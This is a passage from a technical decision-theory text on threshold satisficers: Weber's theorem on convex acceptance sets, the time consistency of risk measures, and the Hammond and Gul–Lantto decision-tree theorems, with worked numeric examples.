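The satisficer's two classes are convex because a straight boundary separates them. Conversely, under two further conditions, any agent that sorts lotteries into two convex classes gives the same verdicts as some threshold satisficer, even if it has no utilities or threshold in mind. Convexity also keeps the verdicts consistent over time, though only in a weak sense.

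### From convex classes to a threshold

The main result comes from mathematical finance. A regulator decides which financial positions a bank may hold, and each position is a lottery over amounts of money. A *risk measure* gives the smallest amount of cash that the bank would have to add to make a position acceptable. If that amount is zero or less, the position is acceptable as it stands. Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, asked when the acceptable lotteries and the unacceptable ones both form convex sets. His theorem uses two further conditions:

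- *Closure*: if a sequence of acceptable lotteries converges to another lottery, that lottery is acceptable too. Weber uses a demanding definition of convergence, which makes the condition easy to meet.
- *Mixing*: there is some sure amount so comfortably acceptable that it remains acceptable after the regulator mixes in a small enough chance of any unacceptable amount.

Weber proves that, given the mixing condition, both sets are convex and the acceptance set is closed if and only if there are a utility function and a threshold such that the acceptable lotteries are those whose expected utility reaches the threshold. The utility function never falls as the amount of money rises, and the threshold lies strictly between the function's extremes. A regulator that meets these conditions is therefore a threshold satisficer, even if it has never assigned a utility to anything. Dekel's representation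 needs a continuum of levels, each with its own utilities.

Weber's proof constructs the utilities from the verdicts alone. Suppose an observer watches an agent accept and reject lotteries, and sets the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 30. If the agent accepts up to a two-thirds chance of the worst outcome with the best otherwise, the threshold on this scale is ⅓ × 30 = 10. The observer can then place any other outcome:

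- If a third outcome is acceptable for certain but not with any chance of the worst outcome mixed in, its utility is exactly 10.
- If a fourth is acceptable with up to an even chance of the worst outcome, its utility is 20, because half of 20 is 10.
- If a fifth is unacceptable for certain, but the agent accepts up to an 80 per cent chance of it with the best outcome otherwise, its utility u solves 0.8u + 0.2 × 30 = 10, so it is 5.

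### Why the boundary is straight

For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem. If two convex sets share no points, some flat boundary has one set on each side, although either set may touch the boundary. In the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, this boundary is a straight line.

A flat boundary consists of the lotteries at which some linear function of the probabilities takes a fixed value. Such a function assigns a number to each sure outcome, and its value at any other lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers are therefore utilities, the function is an expected utility and the fixed value is the threshold.

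Every lottery strictly above the boundary is acceptable and every lottery strictly below it is not, so only the lotteries on the boundary remain to be classified. Let p be one of these, and let r be a lottery strictly above the boundary. Mixtures of p with smaller and smaller chances of r all lie above the boundary, so they are acceptable. They converge to p, and the set of acceptable lotteries is closed, so p is acceptable.

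This step needs at least one lottery strictly above the boundary, which the mixing condition guarantees. Suppose every acceptable lottery lay on the boundary. Then the comfortable sure amount would lie on it, and so would its acceptable mixtures with each unacceptable amount. A flat boundary that contains two points of a line contains the whole line, so every unacceptable amount would also lie on it. The boundary would then contain all the sure outcomes, which are the corners of the triangle, and so could not separate any lotteries, which is a contradiction.

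Weber extends the result to other bounded distributions by approximating each one with finite lotteries that dominate it. The argument for finite lotteries does not require the outcomes to be money, so it covers lotteries over any finite set of outcomes.

### When a second criterion breaks ties

Without closure, an agent can accept some lotteries on the boundary and reject others. Let the outcomes have utilities 0, 10 and 30, and suppose an agent accepts every lottery with an expected value above 10 and rejects every lottery with one below 10. When the expected value is exactly 10, it accepts the lottery if the chance of 0 is at most one third and rejects it otherwise. It therefore accepts a sure 10 but rejects a one-third chance of 30 with 0 otherwise.

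Both of its classes are convex. If two acceptable lotteries have an expected value of exactly 10, so does any mixture of them, and the chance of 0 in the mixture is still at most one third. If either has an expected value above 10, so does every proper mixture. The same reasoning applies to the rejected lotteries. But no choice of utilities and threshold reproduces these verdicts. The boundary would have to be the line where expected value is exactly 10, and a threshold satisficer gives the same verdict everywhere on its boundary, while these verdicts differ along that line.

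Weber's regulator cannot break ties this way, because it defines acceptability by the cash a position needs. If a position is exactly on the boundary, adding any cash, however little, lifts it above the boundary. The required amount is therefore zero, and the position is already acceptable. A tie-breaking rule is possible only where cash cannot be added, as with lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes.

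The mixing condition excludes a different kind of agent. Suppose there is a fourth outcome, ruin, and the agent accepts a lottery only if it has no chance of ruin and an expected value of at least 10. This acceptance set is closed and both classes are convex, but only a utility of minus infinity for ruin would fit the agent's verdicts. The agent accepts a one-third chance of 30 with 0 otherwise but rejects a sure 0, so the utility of 30 must be strictly above the acceptance threshold. If ruin had a finite utility, a lottery that gives 30 except for a small enough chance of ruin would also have an expected utility above the threshold, but the agent rejects it.

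Weber gives the worst-case measure as an example of a rule that the mixing condition excludes. Under this measure, a position is acceptable only if its worst possible outcome is acceptable, which is Simon's rule for risky options. The rule can still be written as a threshold on expected utility, with a utility of 1 for satisfactory outcomes, 0 for the others and a threshold of 1. But Weber's theorem does not allow the threshold to equal the highest utility.

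The tie-breaking agent checks the expected value and then the chance of 0. The agent that avoids ruin first checks the chance of ruin and, if there is none, checks the expected value. With finitely many outcomes, convexity alone guarantees that a list of expected-utility criteria like these, applied in order, separates the two classes. The separating hyperplane theorem gives the first criterion. The lotteries on the boundary also divide into two convex classes, in fewer dimensions, so one can apply the theorem repeatedly until no ties remain. Weber's two conditions shorten the list to one criterion.

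### Rules that fail convexity

Two indifference classes need not both be convex. Consider an agent that accepts a lottery if its variance is at most 1. It accepts a sure 0 and a sure 100, which have zero variance, but rejects an even mixture of them, which has a variance of 2,500. This violates indifference betweenness, because the agent regards the two sure outcomes as equally good and the mixture as worse. Its rejection set is still convex, because the variance of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the two variances.

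*Average value at risk*, a rule used in finance, fails in the same way. It requires the average of a lottery's worst outcomes, such as those in the worst half of the probability, to be acceptable. Weber shows that its acceptance set is not convex, whatever share of the probability it covers. For example, suppose the average over the worst half must be at least 0. A sure 0 passes. So does a lottery that yields −10 with probability ¼ and 10 otherwise, since its worst half consists of −10 and 10 in equal parts. An even mixture of the two yields −10 with probability ⅛, 0 with probability ½ and 10 with probability ⅜. The mixture fails because its worst half contains zeros in place of the tens and averages −2.5.

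Value at risk, which limits the chance of a loss, has convex classes. A 5 per cent limit is equivalent to requiring an expected utility of at least 0.95, where any loss has utility 0 and any other outcome has utility 1. Weber's theorem therefore covers agents with very crude utility functions, as long as they use expected utility.

A more familiar kind of convexity in finance concerns diversification. If two positions pay 0 and 100 for certain, tossing a coin to decide which to hold is risky, but holding half of each pays a sure 50. Weber proves that a threshold on expected utility favours diversification exactly when the utility function is concave, so that each further unit of money adds no more utility than the one before. If scaling all the amounts up or down must also leave the verdicts unchanged, the only rules left weigh expected gains against expected losses, with at least as much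 weight on the losses.

In *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014) relax Weber's additional conditions but consider only risk measures that favour diversification. They find that those with the CxLS property are a generalized version of the same expected-utility rules. CxLS stands for convex level sets and is the same property as indifference betweenness, which means that if a risk measure gives two lotteries the same value, it gives any mixture of them that value too.

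Convex level sets also matter in statistics. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Osband that a measure can be defined as the forecast that minimizes an expected loss only if its level sets are convex. If the same forecast is best for p and for q, it is also best for any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under p and q.

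### Verdicts today and tomorrow

Suppose an agent judges a lottery today, gets news tomorrow about how it will turn out, and then judges what remains, with no choices to make in between. Weber calls the agent *acceptance consistent* if it accepts today any lottery it is certain to accept tomorrow. In support of this condition, Weber asks, "Why should we reject a position today, if we accept it tomorrow anyway?" The agent is *rejection consistent* if it rejects today any lottery it is certain to reject tomorrow.

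The threshold satisficer meets both conditions. Let π(s) be the probability of news s, and let E(p | s) be the expected value of lottery p once that news has arrived. By the law of iterated expectations,

E(p) = Σ π(s) E(p | s).

If every E(p | s) is at least t, their average is too, so p is satisfactory today. If every E(p | s) is below t, so is their average, and p is unsatisfactory today.

Weber's general theorem has the same structure. Today's lottery is a mixture of the lotteries that may remain tomorrow, weighted by the probabilities of the news. If every mixture of acceptable lotteries is acceptable, an agent that is sure to accept tomorrow must accept today. The converse holds when the news can be any random draw. Any mixture of acceptable lotteries can then be today's lottery, with the news determining which of them remains. The agent is sure to accept tomorrow, so acceptance consistency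 requires it to accept the mixture today. The same argument links rejection consistency to the convexity of the rejection set.

Because the news can take infinitely many values, the theorem requires each set to contain mixtures of infinitely many of its lotteries. Lacker (2015), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*, notes that ordinary convexity is enough for the acceptance set, which is closed, but may not be for the rejection set. The satisficer's rejection set still meets the requirement, since an average of infinitely many numbers below t is below t.

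An agent whose acceptance set is not convex can reject a coin toss between two lotteries today, even though it knows it will accept whichever one remains tomorrow. The agent that limits variance does this when the coin decides between a sure 0 and a sure 100. The agent that looks at the average over the worst half does it when the coin decides between the two lotteries in the earlier example.

Consistency also restricts how the threshold can change. Suppose the threshold is 10 today and 12 tomorrow. The agent accepts a sure 11 today although it is certain to reject 11 tomorrow, which violates rejection consistency. If the threshold instead falls to 8, the agent rejects a sure 9 today although it is certain to accept 9 tomorrow, which violates acceptance consistency. Weber proves more generally that an agent meeting both conditions must use the same acceptance set at every date.

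This relies on his assumption that the verdict depends only on the remaining lottery, not on which news arrived. If the threshold could depend on the news, an agent with a threshold of 10 today could use 12 after heads and 8 after tails. A lottery that passes in both cases has an expected value today of at least 10, and one that fails in both has an expected value below 10.

Together, Weber's results show that an agent has the same two convex classes at every date if it judges lotteries only by their distributions and is both acceptance and rejection consistent. If it also meets the closure and mixing conditions, it must be a threshold satisficer with fixed utilities and a fixed threshold. Weber also requires the agent to favour diversification, which makes the utility function concave, and concludes that such rules are a good basis for evaluating financial positions over time. These results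 are probably the best argument for a threshold on expected utility among rules that give only two verdicts, but they do not show that an agent should have only two.

Roorda and Schumacher (2012), in *Membership Conditions for Consistent Families of Risk Measures*, call the two conditions together *sequential consistency*. They show that it is equivalent to requiring today's value of a position to lie between the lowest and highest values it may have tomorrow, as expected values always do. Roorda and Schumacher (2015), in *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*, describe the idea as ruling out predictable changes of verdict.

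The agent's judgment of a lottery can still change unpredictably. With a threshold of 10, a coin flip between 20 and 0 is satisfactory today but becomes unsatisfactory if the coin lands tails, which the agent could not have known beforehand. For any lottery that is satisfactory today, there must be some possible news after which it is still satisfactory, and the same holds for unsatisfactory lotteries.

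### Why verdicts can't be combined

Acceptance and rejection consistency apply only when tomorrow's verdict is certain. If it depends on the news, tomorrow's possible verdicts do not determine today's. The table shows four bets on a fair coin, with a threshold of 10.

| Heads, tails | Verdict after heads | Verdict after tails | Expected value today | Verdict today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 15 | satisfactory | satisfactory | 13.5 | satisfactory |
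| 20, 0 | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | 10 | satisfactory |
| 10, 0 | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | 5 | unsatisfactory |
| 9, 4 | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | 6.5 | unsatisfactory |

The bets (20, 0) and (10, 0) get the same verdict after heads and the same verdict after tails, but only (20, 0) is satisfactory today. So no formula that uses only tomorrow's verdicts and their probabilities could give the right answer for both bets.

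The same holds for any probabilities, not just those of a fair coin. Suppose the threshold lies strictly between the lowest and highest utilities, and the verdict will be "satisfactory" after some news and "unsatisfactory" after other news. If the satisfactory branches only just reach the threshold, the unsatisfactory ones bring the average below it. If the satisfactory branches yield the highest utility and the unsatisfactory ones fall only just short of the threshold, the average is above it. Mixed verdicts therefore always leave today's verdict open.

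The exception is a threshold equal to the highest utility. Any shortfall in any branch then makes the whole lottery unsatisfactory, so a lottery is satisfactory today exactly when it is certain to be satisfactory tomorrow. An agent that follows Simon's rule can therefore work backwards from verdicts alone. Combining verdicts requires that replacing one satisfactory outcome with another, as when the bet (20, 0) becomes (10, 0), never change the verdict on the whole lottery. This requirement is the independence axiom for indifference, which is why the same agent was the exception when mixing broke indifference.

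The literature on risk measures distinguishes several strengths of this kind of consistency. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, describe them by what a position is compared with. The weak conditions use only comparisons with a fixed sum of money, and are equivalent to Weber's. A middle version allows comparison with any amount that will be known by tomorrow. The strong version allows comparison with any position, and requires that two positions certain to be equally good tomorrow be equally good today.

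If "equally good" means "given the same verdict", the satisficer meets only the weak conditions. The bets (20, 0) and (10, 0) are a counterexample to the middle version, since the coin settles both by tomorrow. If "equally good" means "equal in expected value", the satisficer's calculations meet the strong version too, because today's expected value is the average of tomorrow's.

A regulator who sets cash requirements has a similar problem, even though a cash requirement contains more information than a verdict. Acciaio and Penner note that a regulator with a fixed utility function and threshold satisfies both weak conditions, but in general cannot replace tomorrow's position with its cash requirement and still get the right requirement today. Lacker relates being able to do this to a property he calls *shift-convexity*, which requires that if one position is acceptable, and a second is acceptable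 given any result of the first, then holding both is acceptable.

A limit on the chance of a loss fails this test. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and two independent positions each lose 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pay nothing. Each is acceptable, but the chance of losing something on the pair is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. Lacker concludes from a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that, under technical conditions, only three kinds of risk measure among those that favour diversification allow the full calculation in cash: the expected value, the worst case and the *entropic* measures, which use an exponential utility function.

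It is debatable whether a regulator should want the strong version, which Roorda and Schumacher argue can make requirements too strict. If a regulator measures next year's risk cautiously and then applies the same caution to the result to measure this year's risk, the caution accumulates. In their view, even a well-chosen cash requirement in a future state does not describe the position in that state well enough to determine a reasonable requirement today. The satisficer's verdicts are a more extreme case. If the satisficer treated every satisfactory branch as worth only 10 and every unsatisfactory one as worth 0, it would reject every bet with mixed verdicts, including (20, 0).

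But it is the strong version that lets an agent plan backwards from the end, one step at a time. The satisficer can still plan this way if it keeps track of expected values and applies the threshold only at the start. It can't do so by applying the threshold at each later date and carrying back only whether each option met it.

Sally's game show has the same structure. Taking the 9 and holding out for 10 are both satisfactory after a win and unsatisfactory after a loss. Before the toss, only holding out is satisfactory. Neither plan involves a predictable change of verdict, so neither violates acceptance or rejection consistency. The difficulty arises because Sally chooses after winning the toss, when both options are satisfactory and her verdicts no longer distinguish them. Weber's conditions compare judgements of one fixed lottery at two dates and do not cover choices that an agent makes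 along the way.

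## Do the decision-tree theorems for betweenness preferences apply to it?

Economists use decision trees to represent choices made partway through a gamble, like Sally's, and two theorems about these trees bear on her case. The first shows that an agent can keep to its plans and ignore the past in every tree only if its preferences satisfy independence. This theorem applies fully to the threshold satisficer. The second shows that agents with betweenness preferences can keep to their plans while meeting three weaker conditions. It assumes monotonicity, which the satisficer violates, so it does not apply to the satisficer. The satisficer also violates all three of the weaker conditions.

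### Plans in a two-stage tree

Gul and Lantto study trees with two stages. The agent first picks an *initial action*, which is a lottery over *final decision nodes*. At whichever node it reaches, the agent then picks one of a finite set of lotteries over prizes. A plan (Gul and Lantto say "strategy") consists of an initial action and a choice at every final node that action may lead to. Multiplying the probabilities along each path turns the plan into a single lottery over prizes. In Sally's game show, the only initial action is the coin toss, and her two plans differ only in whether she takes the 9 or holds out for 10 after a win.

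Gul and Lantto call an agent *consistent* if it has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and, in every tree, is willing to follow exactly those plans whose lotteries rank highest among the plans in that tree. Its later choices therefore always carry out a plan that was best at the start.

A consistent threshold satisficer is willing to follow any satisfactory plan if the tree contains one. If the tree contains none, all plans are equally bad and it is willing to follow any of them. If Sally is consistent, she turns down the 9, because taking it would make the whole plan worth 8.5, which is below her threshold of 9.

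### Consistency or consequentialism

*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) sets out the best-known theorem about such trees. In Gul and Lantto's version, agents that are both consistent and *consequentialist* must satisfy independence. An agent is consequentialist if the options it is willing to choose at a final node do not depend on the tree containing the node.

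The argument compares two trees. In the first, the agent chooses between p and q. In the second, it faces the same choice with probability a and otherwise gets r. If it is willing to choose p in the first tree, consequentialism requires it to be willing to choose p at the choice node in the second. Since it is also consistent, the mixture of p and r must be at least as good as the mixture of q and r. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, it is unwilling to choose q in either tree, so the mixture with p must be strictly better. Mixing with r therefore preserves the ranking of p and q, as independence requires.

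The satisficer violates independence, so it can't be both consistent and consequentialist. Suppose its threshold is 10 and a fair coin decides whether it gets to choose:

| Options after heads | Result of tails | Acceptable if offered alone | Expected values of the two plans | Acceptable as part of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 8 | 30 | only 12 | 21 and 19 | either |
| 12 or 30 | 0 | either | 6 and 15 | only 30 |

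A consequentialist satisficer chooses as if the options were offered alone, whereas a consistent one chooses by the expected value of the plan. When tails yields 30, consequentialism makes the agent needlessly strict, because the agent insists on 12 when 8 would be enough. When tails yields 0, consequentialism makes the agent too lax, because it may take the 12 and end up with a gamble worth 6 when one worth 15 was available. Sally has the same problem if she takes the 9.

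Hammond himself does not start from a ranking of lotteries. He starts from behaviour in decision trees and imposes three axioms:

- The agent's rule of behaviour covers every finite tree.
- Its behaviour at a node is the same whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the part that remains from that node on.
- The lotteries it is willing to end up with depend only on which lotteries are available, not on the shape of the tree.

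Hammond calls the axiom about the remaining part of the tree "consistency", while Gul and Lantto call it "consequentialism". He calls the axiom about the shape of the tree "consequentialism", while they treat it as part of "consistency".

Hammond shows that these axioms imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. They imply nothing further, since any such ranking meets all three axioms. In particular, they do not imply expected utility. Hammond's example is an agent that prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of one particular outcome, and looks at the chance of a second outcome only to break ties. Its ranking satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it. Excluding such agents requires a further axiom of continuity. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* returns to deriving the axioms of choice from behaviour in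 trees.

Hammond uses continuity only after establishing independence, and he does not use monotonicity at all. The satisficer's unusual behaviour with respect to these two conditions therefore does not exempt it from his derivation of independence.

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, point out that such arguments also rely on *invariance*, the principle that the order in which an agent learns about events does not affect its evaluation of a plan. An agent that rejects expected utility can therefore keep consistency and consequentialism if it cares about that order. The satisficer can't do this, because it judges plans by their expected value, which does not depend on the order.

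Sarin and Wakker's other suggestion is more useful. They argue that an agent need not follow the same principles in every tree, and may follow all of them in trees where they don't conflict. For example, the satisficer can do this in a tree that yields exactly the threshold whenever the agent does not reach its choice, because mixing with such a lottery preserves every ranking, but trees like that will be rare.

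*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* rejects the claim that consistency, consequentialism and departures from expected utility are incompatible. The usual arguments for that claim rest on the assumption that the events in the tree are the contingencies the decision maker has in mind, and the paper objects that this may be false. The objection is more promising for people facing vague uncertainty than for Sally, who knows about the coin and its odds.

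So the satisficer has to give something up. Hammond thinks the requirement to choose based only on the remaining tree is almost a tautology, because an agent that has reached a node faces only what remains, whatever it planned earlier. Machina rejects the requirement for agents who care about risks they have already borne. Gul and Lantto find Machina's argument compelling and look for a weaker requirement to replace it.

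### Three weaker conditions

Gul and Lantto's main theorem is that, for consistent agents with monotone and continuous rankings, indifference betweenness is equivalent to each of three conditions: weak consequentialism, dynamic programming solvability and status-quo-dependent expected utility maximization. They conclude that anyone who wants a theory of preferences to extend reasonably to decision trees should restrict it to betweenness preferences.

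The satisficer is consistent if it follows only satisfactory plans, and it satisfies indifference betweenness. But with a threshold of 10, it fails all three conditions.

*Weak consequentialism* applies at a node if the agent could have obtained every option there as an overall lottery from the start, and one of those options, p, was among the best lotteries in the whole tree. If one of the agent's best plans leads through such a node, changing the choice there to p must leave the plan among the best. Gul and Lantto defend this by arguing that the agent has no reason to be disappointed at the node, because one of the best lotteries is still available, and no reason to be elated, because it has no option that it lacked before.

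Now let the satisficer choose at the start between a sure 100, a sure 10 and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it gets to choose between 100 and 10, and if the coin lands tails, it gets −80. The available lotteries are:

| Plan | Expected value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Take 100 at the start | 100 | satisfactory |
| Take 10 at the start | 10 | satisfactory |
| Toss the coin, take 100 after heads | 10 | satisfactory |
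| Toss the coin, take 10 after heads | −35 | unsatisfactory |

A sure 10 is among the best lotteries in the tree, and so is tossing the coin and taking 100 after heads. The choice after heads offers nothing new, so weak consequentialism requires that the agent also be willing to toss the coin and take 10, but that plan is worth −35. A consistent satisficer has to insist on 100 after heads, because its shifted threshold there is 10 + (10 − (−80)) = 100. It needs the extra 90 to make up for a bad result that did not happen.

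The problem does not arise in Gul and Lantto's own example. In their tree, the agent can take p immediately or enter a lottery that either lets it choose between p and q or gives it q. If p and q are equally good, weak consequentialism requires the mixture of the two to be at least as good as p. The satisficer meets this requirement because a mixture of two satisfactory lotteries is satisfactory. It can fail only when the rest of the plan is unsatisfactory, as −80 is.

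*Dynamic programming solvability* requires that if two plans with the same initial action are both best, so is any plan that follows one of them at some nodes and the other at the rest. Without this condition, an agent could not always solve a tree one node at a time, because the best choice at one node could depend on what the agent plans to do at another. In Gul and Lantto's example, a commuter thinks two plans are best. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. The commuter must then be equally happy to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny.

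Suppose a fair coin gives the satisficer a choice between 20 and 0 after heads, and between 20 and 1 after tails. The four plans have these expected values:

| | Take 20 after tails | Take 1 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take 20 after heads | 20 | 10.5 |
| Take 0 after heads | 10 | 0.5 |

The agent is willing to take 20 after heads and 1 after tails, or 0 after heads and 20 after tails. But if it follows the second plan after heads and the first after tails, it gets 0 or 1, which is unsatisfactory. The amount it needs after heads depends on its plan for tails. If it plans to take 1 after tails, it needs at least 19 after heads, but if it plans to take 20 after tails, 0 is enough.

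The satisficer meets a weaker version of the condition. Two plans can exchange choices to form two complementary new plans, whose expected values have the same sum as those of the originals (here 20 + 0.5 = 10.5 + 10). So if both originals are satisfactory, at least one of the new plans must be satisfactory, but the agent can't tell which one by looking at a single node.

Under *status-quo-dependent expected utility maximization*, the agent may have a different utility function for each tree, but within each tree it is willing to follow exactly the plans that maximize that function's expected value. The motivation is evidence that people's attitudes to risk change with the wealth they are used to. Gul and Lantto let the status quo matter only through the lotteries it makes available.

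In any one tree, the disappointment-averse agent from the earlier examples behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with a single utility function, which depends on the value of the tree's best plan. An outcome's utility is the outcome minus that value, with shortfalls counted twice. If the best plan has a value of 10, outcomes of 0, 10 and 30 have utilities of −20, 0 and 20, so an even chance of 0 or 30 is as good as a sure 10. If the best plan has a value of 20, the same outcomes have utilities of −40, −20 and 10.

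A single utility function cannot always represent the satisficer's choices. Suppose it chooses among a sure 20, a sure 0 and an even mixture of the two. The expected values are 20, 0 and 10, so it is willing to choose the sure 20 or the mixture, but not the sure 0. For any utility function u, the mixture's expected utility is halfway between u(20) and u(0). If the mixture does as well as the sure 20, u(0) must equal u(20), so any utility function that selects both of them also selects the sure 0.

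All three failures occur because the satisficer can accept a combination that contains an unacceptable part when a surplus in another part makes up for it. If an expected-utility maximizer has a mixture and both of its components on the menu, it is willing to choose the mixture only if it is willing to choose each component.

### Where the proof fails

Gul and Lantto's theorem does not apply to the satisficer, because the satisficer violates monotonicity, one of the theorem's assumptions. The satisficer is therefore not a counterexample, although it can be consistent and vacuously meets the theorem's continuity condition.

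The proof that betweenness implies weak consequentialism shows why monotonicity is needed. Take one of the agent's best plans. Let m be the lottery it selects at the node in question, and let q be what it yields if the agent does not reach that node. Let p be the option at the node that was also among the best lotteries at the start. The proof has four steps:

1. The plan is a mixture of m and q, and it is as good as p, since both are among the best in the tree.
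2. m is no better than p, because m was also available at the start.
3. q cannot be worse than p. If it were, the plan would mix something no better than p with something worse than p, so by strict betweenness it would be worse than p.
4. Since q is at least as good as p, a mixture of p and q is at least as good as p, so the agent can switch from m to p.

In the tree with the −80, m is 100, q is −80 and p is 10. For the satisficer, 100 is no better than 10 and −80 is worse than 10, but an even mixture of 100 and −80 is as good as 10. Step 3 therefore fails, because it requires strict betweenness, which Gul and Lantto obtain from monotonicity.

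Their proof of the other two conditions uses Dekel's representation. It takes the best plan in the tree and the utilities at that plan's level. The plans at least as good as the best one lie on or above a straight line, and no plan in the tree lies above it because none is better than the best. The plans in the tree that lie on the line therefore maximize expected utility for those utilities. This gives the status-quo condition, and solvability follows because expected-utility maximizers can always solve a tree one node at a time. The satisficer also has a straight line, but it accepts plans above the line as well as on it, so a plan it accepts need not maximize expected utility.

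The satisficer violates the closed-set version of continuity, but this does not explain why it fails the three conditions. The agent that averages first and then caps the result at 10 also fails them, although the value it gives a lottery changes continuously with the probabilities. Its indifference classes are convex, and it violates monotonicity only above the cap. In any tree with a satisfactory plan, it accepts the same plans as the threshold satisficer, so it fails the conditions in the same trees.

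These failures occur at any threshold strictly between the lowest and highest utilities, not just 10, because a surplus on one branch can then make up for a small enough shortfall on another.

If the threshold equals the highest utility, no outcome can exceed it. Suppose both are 30. If the tree contains a satisfactory plan, that plan yields 30 on every branch. Recombining two such plans gives another satisfactory plan, and so does switching to a sure 30 at any node. Maximizing expected value with the agent's own utilities selects exactly these plans, since no other plan averages 30. If the tree contains no satisfactory plan, the agent accepts all plans, as would a maximizer with a constant utility function. An agent with this threshold therefore meets all three conditions, though it still violates monotonicity. Among threshold satisficers, the conditions hold exactly when mixing preserves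 indifference.

### Folding back without certainty equivalents

*Folding back* is the usual procedure for solving a tree from the end. In Sarin and Wakker's version, the agent replaces each chance node with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that is as good as the lottery. It then replaces each decision node with the highest certainty equivalent available there, and continues until it reaches the start. Sarin and Wakker assume that preferences are continuous and that raising any outcome of a plan makes the plan strictly better, so every lottery has exactly one certainty equivalent.

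The satisficer's lotteries have too many certainty equivalents. A coin flip between 20 and 0 is as good as a sure 10, but also as good as a sure 15 or a sure 1,000. The procedure does not specify which amount to substitute, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a plan pays 12 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its expected value is 6, which is unsatisfactory. But the satisficer ranks 12 and 20 as equally good, and substituting 20 for 12 raises the expected value to 10, which is satisfactory. Using one fixed amount for all satisfactory lotteries and another for all unsatisfactory ones does not help, because knowing whether each lottery is satisfactory is not enough to determine whether a combination of them is.

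Sarin and Wakker also ask whether an agent can fold back while using the same kind of model both at each stage of the tree and to evaluate whole plans directly. They call this *sequential consistency*. For betweenness models, they find that it allows departures from expected utility only at the first stage, and that the agent must maximize expected utility at the second. For rank-dependent models, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, the agent must maximize expected utility at the first stage and can depart from it only at the second. Their theorem does not cover the satisficer, since it assumes strict monotonicity. Still, the procedure that works for the satisficer has the same structure as the betweenness result, because it calculates expected values at later nodes and applies the threshold at the start.

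Gul and Lantto also use certainty equivalents to find a nearly best option without working out the exact value of each, and their method bears on the satisficer. Suppose prizes range from 0 to 20. The agent compares every option with a sure 10, the midpoint. If any options are at least as good, it discards the others, and if none is, it keeps them all. It then repeats the comparison with the midpoint of the remaining half of the range, which is 15 or 5. After k rounds, every remaining option has a certainty equivalent within 20/2ᵏ of the best.

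For an agent that maximizes expected value, the first round of this procedure is the same as the choice rule of a satisficer with a threshold of 10. It keeps every option with an expected value of at least 10, or all the options if none reaches 10. Given options worth 4, 11, 14 and 18, it keeps the last three. The maximizer then compares these with 15 and keeps only 18, while the satisficer stops after the first round. Stopping there is harmless when choosing from a menu, since each remaining option is good enough, but it discards information that the agent would need if the menu were one branch of a larger tree.

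### What backward induction can still do

The satisficer can solve any decision tree by starting from the end if it uses expected values instead of its own verdicts. At each final node, it picks an option with the highest expected value and assigns that value to the node. It then averages these values for each initial action and picks the action with the highest average.

The resulting plan has the highest expected value in the tree, because raising the expected value on any branch raises that of the whole plan. It therefore reaches the threshold if any plan does. If none does, the satisficer is indifferent between them. In the coin tree with choices between 20 and 0 and between 20 and 1, the method selects 20 both times. In the tree with the −80, it selects the sure 100, and for Sally it selects the 10.

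Backward induction therefore reliably gives the satisficer a satisfactory plan, but it is the plan an expected-value maximizer would follow. The satisficer's ranking also permits other plans, such as taking 20 after heads and 1 after tails, which backward induction never produces.

To find all the permitted plans, the agent has to assess combinations of choices. With ten final nodes and two options at each, a single initial action allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, whereas backward induction needs only ten comparisons to find the best. A plan is permitted if its average value over the branches reaches the threshold. This condition restricts all the choices together, so it does not reduce to a list of acceptable options at each node.

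The agent could compromise by accepting any satisfactory option at each node. Acceptance consistency guarantees that the resulting plan is satisfactory if every node has such an option, but the plan may be unsatisfactory if some node has none. For example, suppose the agent can choose between 20 and 12 after heads and gets 1 after tails. Although 12 is satisfactory on its own, taking it gives an unsatisfactory plan worth 6.5, while taking 20 gives a satisfactory plan worth 10.5.

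No other rule of this kind does better. Suppose a rule looks only at the options at a final node, and at some node it permits an option with expected value x although another has a higher expected value, y. Put the node in a tree where the agent reaches it with probability a and otherwise gets

r = (t − ay) / (1 − a).

If t is strictly between the lowest and highest utilities and a is small enough, r is a possible utility. Choosing the better option then makes the whole plan worth exactly t, and choosing the worse one makes it worth less. For example, if t is 10, a rule might permit 19 when 20 is available. If a fair coin gives the agent that choice after heads and 0 after tails, the plan with 20 is worth 10 and the plan with 19 is worth 9.5, so only the plan with 20 reaches the threshold.

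So a consequentialist agent that wants to guarantee a satisfactory plan whenever one exists must maximize expected value at every final node. In a two-stage tree, it can satisfice only in its initial choice, where it may take any action whose expected value reaches the threshold. To have more freedom later, it would have to consider what it would have received on the branches it did not reach.

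## Can it stay consistent by taking past risks into account?

An agent that lets unreached branches affect its choices gives up consequentialism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that agents who violate independence should give it up, and that they can then carry out whatever they plan. His argument applies to the threshold satisficer.

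### Risks the agent has already borne

Hammond held that an agent at a node faces only what remains, because the other branches are gone. Machina replied, in a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, that a risk the agent ran is gone because the agent has consumed it, not "gone in the sense of irrelevant". Similarly, someone who had fish for lunch may want something else for dinner, even though lunch is over. If the value of one branch depends on what the others yield, the agent should judge a later choice together with the risks it ran on the way there.

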